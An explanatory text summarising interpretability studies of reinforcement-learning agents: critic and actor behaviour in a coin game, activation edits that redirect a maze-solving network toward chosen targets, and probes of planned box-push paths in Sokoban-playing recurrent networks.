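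These results are compatible with the coin feature raising the critic's estimate in Hilton's network. The coin and the end wall appear together in every training level, so training cannot determine how the critic divides the credit between them. Hilton and colleagues give an example in which the value should rise by 2% at the end of a level. One network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for a long wall. Another could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. A third could detect the coin but give it no weight, and add 2% for the wall. All three produce the same values on the training levels, but different values when the coin appears without the wall.

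Langosco and colleagues separated the effects of the coin and the end of the level by comparing the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference at any stage.

Understanding the critic completely would not be enough to predict what the agent does. The same team changed the game so that the character could pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. Instead, the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, because the actor had learned to move right even where the critic's values fell.

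A coin detector shows that the network contains information about coins. To find out whether the agent heads for coins, researchers have to move the coin or change the detector's activations, then see whether the agent's route changes.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour more than shape, although both had predicted the reward equally well during training.

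### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) changed a network's activations in this way in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network, from Langosco's team, had learned from 64 × 64 pixel images to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

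The choice was partly predictable from three distances, including the straight-line distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes divide. Using these distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese gave 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance mattered even after the team accounted for path length, which suggests that cheese attracts the agent more when it is close in the image, even if the path to it is long.

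A layer about halfway through the network has 128 units, each with a 16 × 16 map of activations. The team identified by eye 11 units whose activations marked the position of the cheese, then replaced these units' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The 11 units therefore affect the route mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry something else that affects it.

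The team could even redirect the agent by changing one of the layer's 32,768 activations. Setting one position in unit 55's map to 5.5 often made the agent go to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they used the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the agent takes each correct step to the target:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Distance alone does not lower this average. In small mazes without cheese, it was 0.647 when the team edited only unit 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 units. Moving actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the team had not found. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach.

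Subtracting the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding this difference had no effect. The network thus uses its cheese features, but their influence depends on the rest of the maze and on the agent's tendency to head for the corner.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

A network can do well in a maze by representing where things are. In Sokoban, it must also work out the order of future moves, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found plans inside a Sokoban agent, but the agent's input was a symbolic description of each square rather than an image.

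In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same design that does receive pixels. The image is only 10 × 10 pixels, with one pixel for each square and a fixed colour for each kind of object, so the network needs almost no visual processing. It has three layers with memory and runs them three times before each move.

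A linear probe could predict the direction of future box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Researchers then changed the activations so that the probe's output pointed in another direction, and counted how often the agent acted accordingly. This worked 49.3% of the time on average, and 82.5% when success with any of the three alternative directions counted. A second probe, for the agent's own movements, was also fairly accurate, but changing the activations along its directions worked only 7.1% and 20.7% of the time on the same two measures. This suggests that the second probe had mostly not found what the network uses, even though it could decode the agent's movements.

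*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler description of the plan, in which 59 of the network's 96 memory units represent paths. For example, a unit for pushing right is active at the squares from which a box will later move right. Erasing what these 59 units had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 units lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path units lowered it by 41.3%. Direct changes to the units for the agent's own movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe, so the network does use this information.

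The weights show how the network builds a path. Some filters mark the first squares next to boxes and targets, and others extend these marks one square at a time from both ends. If a box has to move right across six squares, a simplified path unit would go from (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) and then to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along a path until the path disappears. If two paths lead in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. Cutting the connections responsible for this suppression in one level left both paths active.

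The 2024 study found little evidence that the network compares alternative plans, partly because no probe could detect a value for each plan. The later study argues that the path activations serve partly as values, and that the network internally optimises towards a learned goal. But these activations don't record the length of a path, although the agent loses some reward with every step. The agent usually takes a shorter path because it connects the box to the target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.
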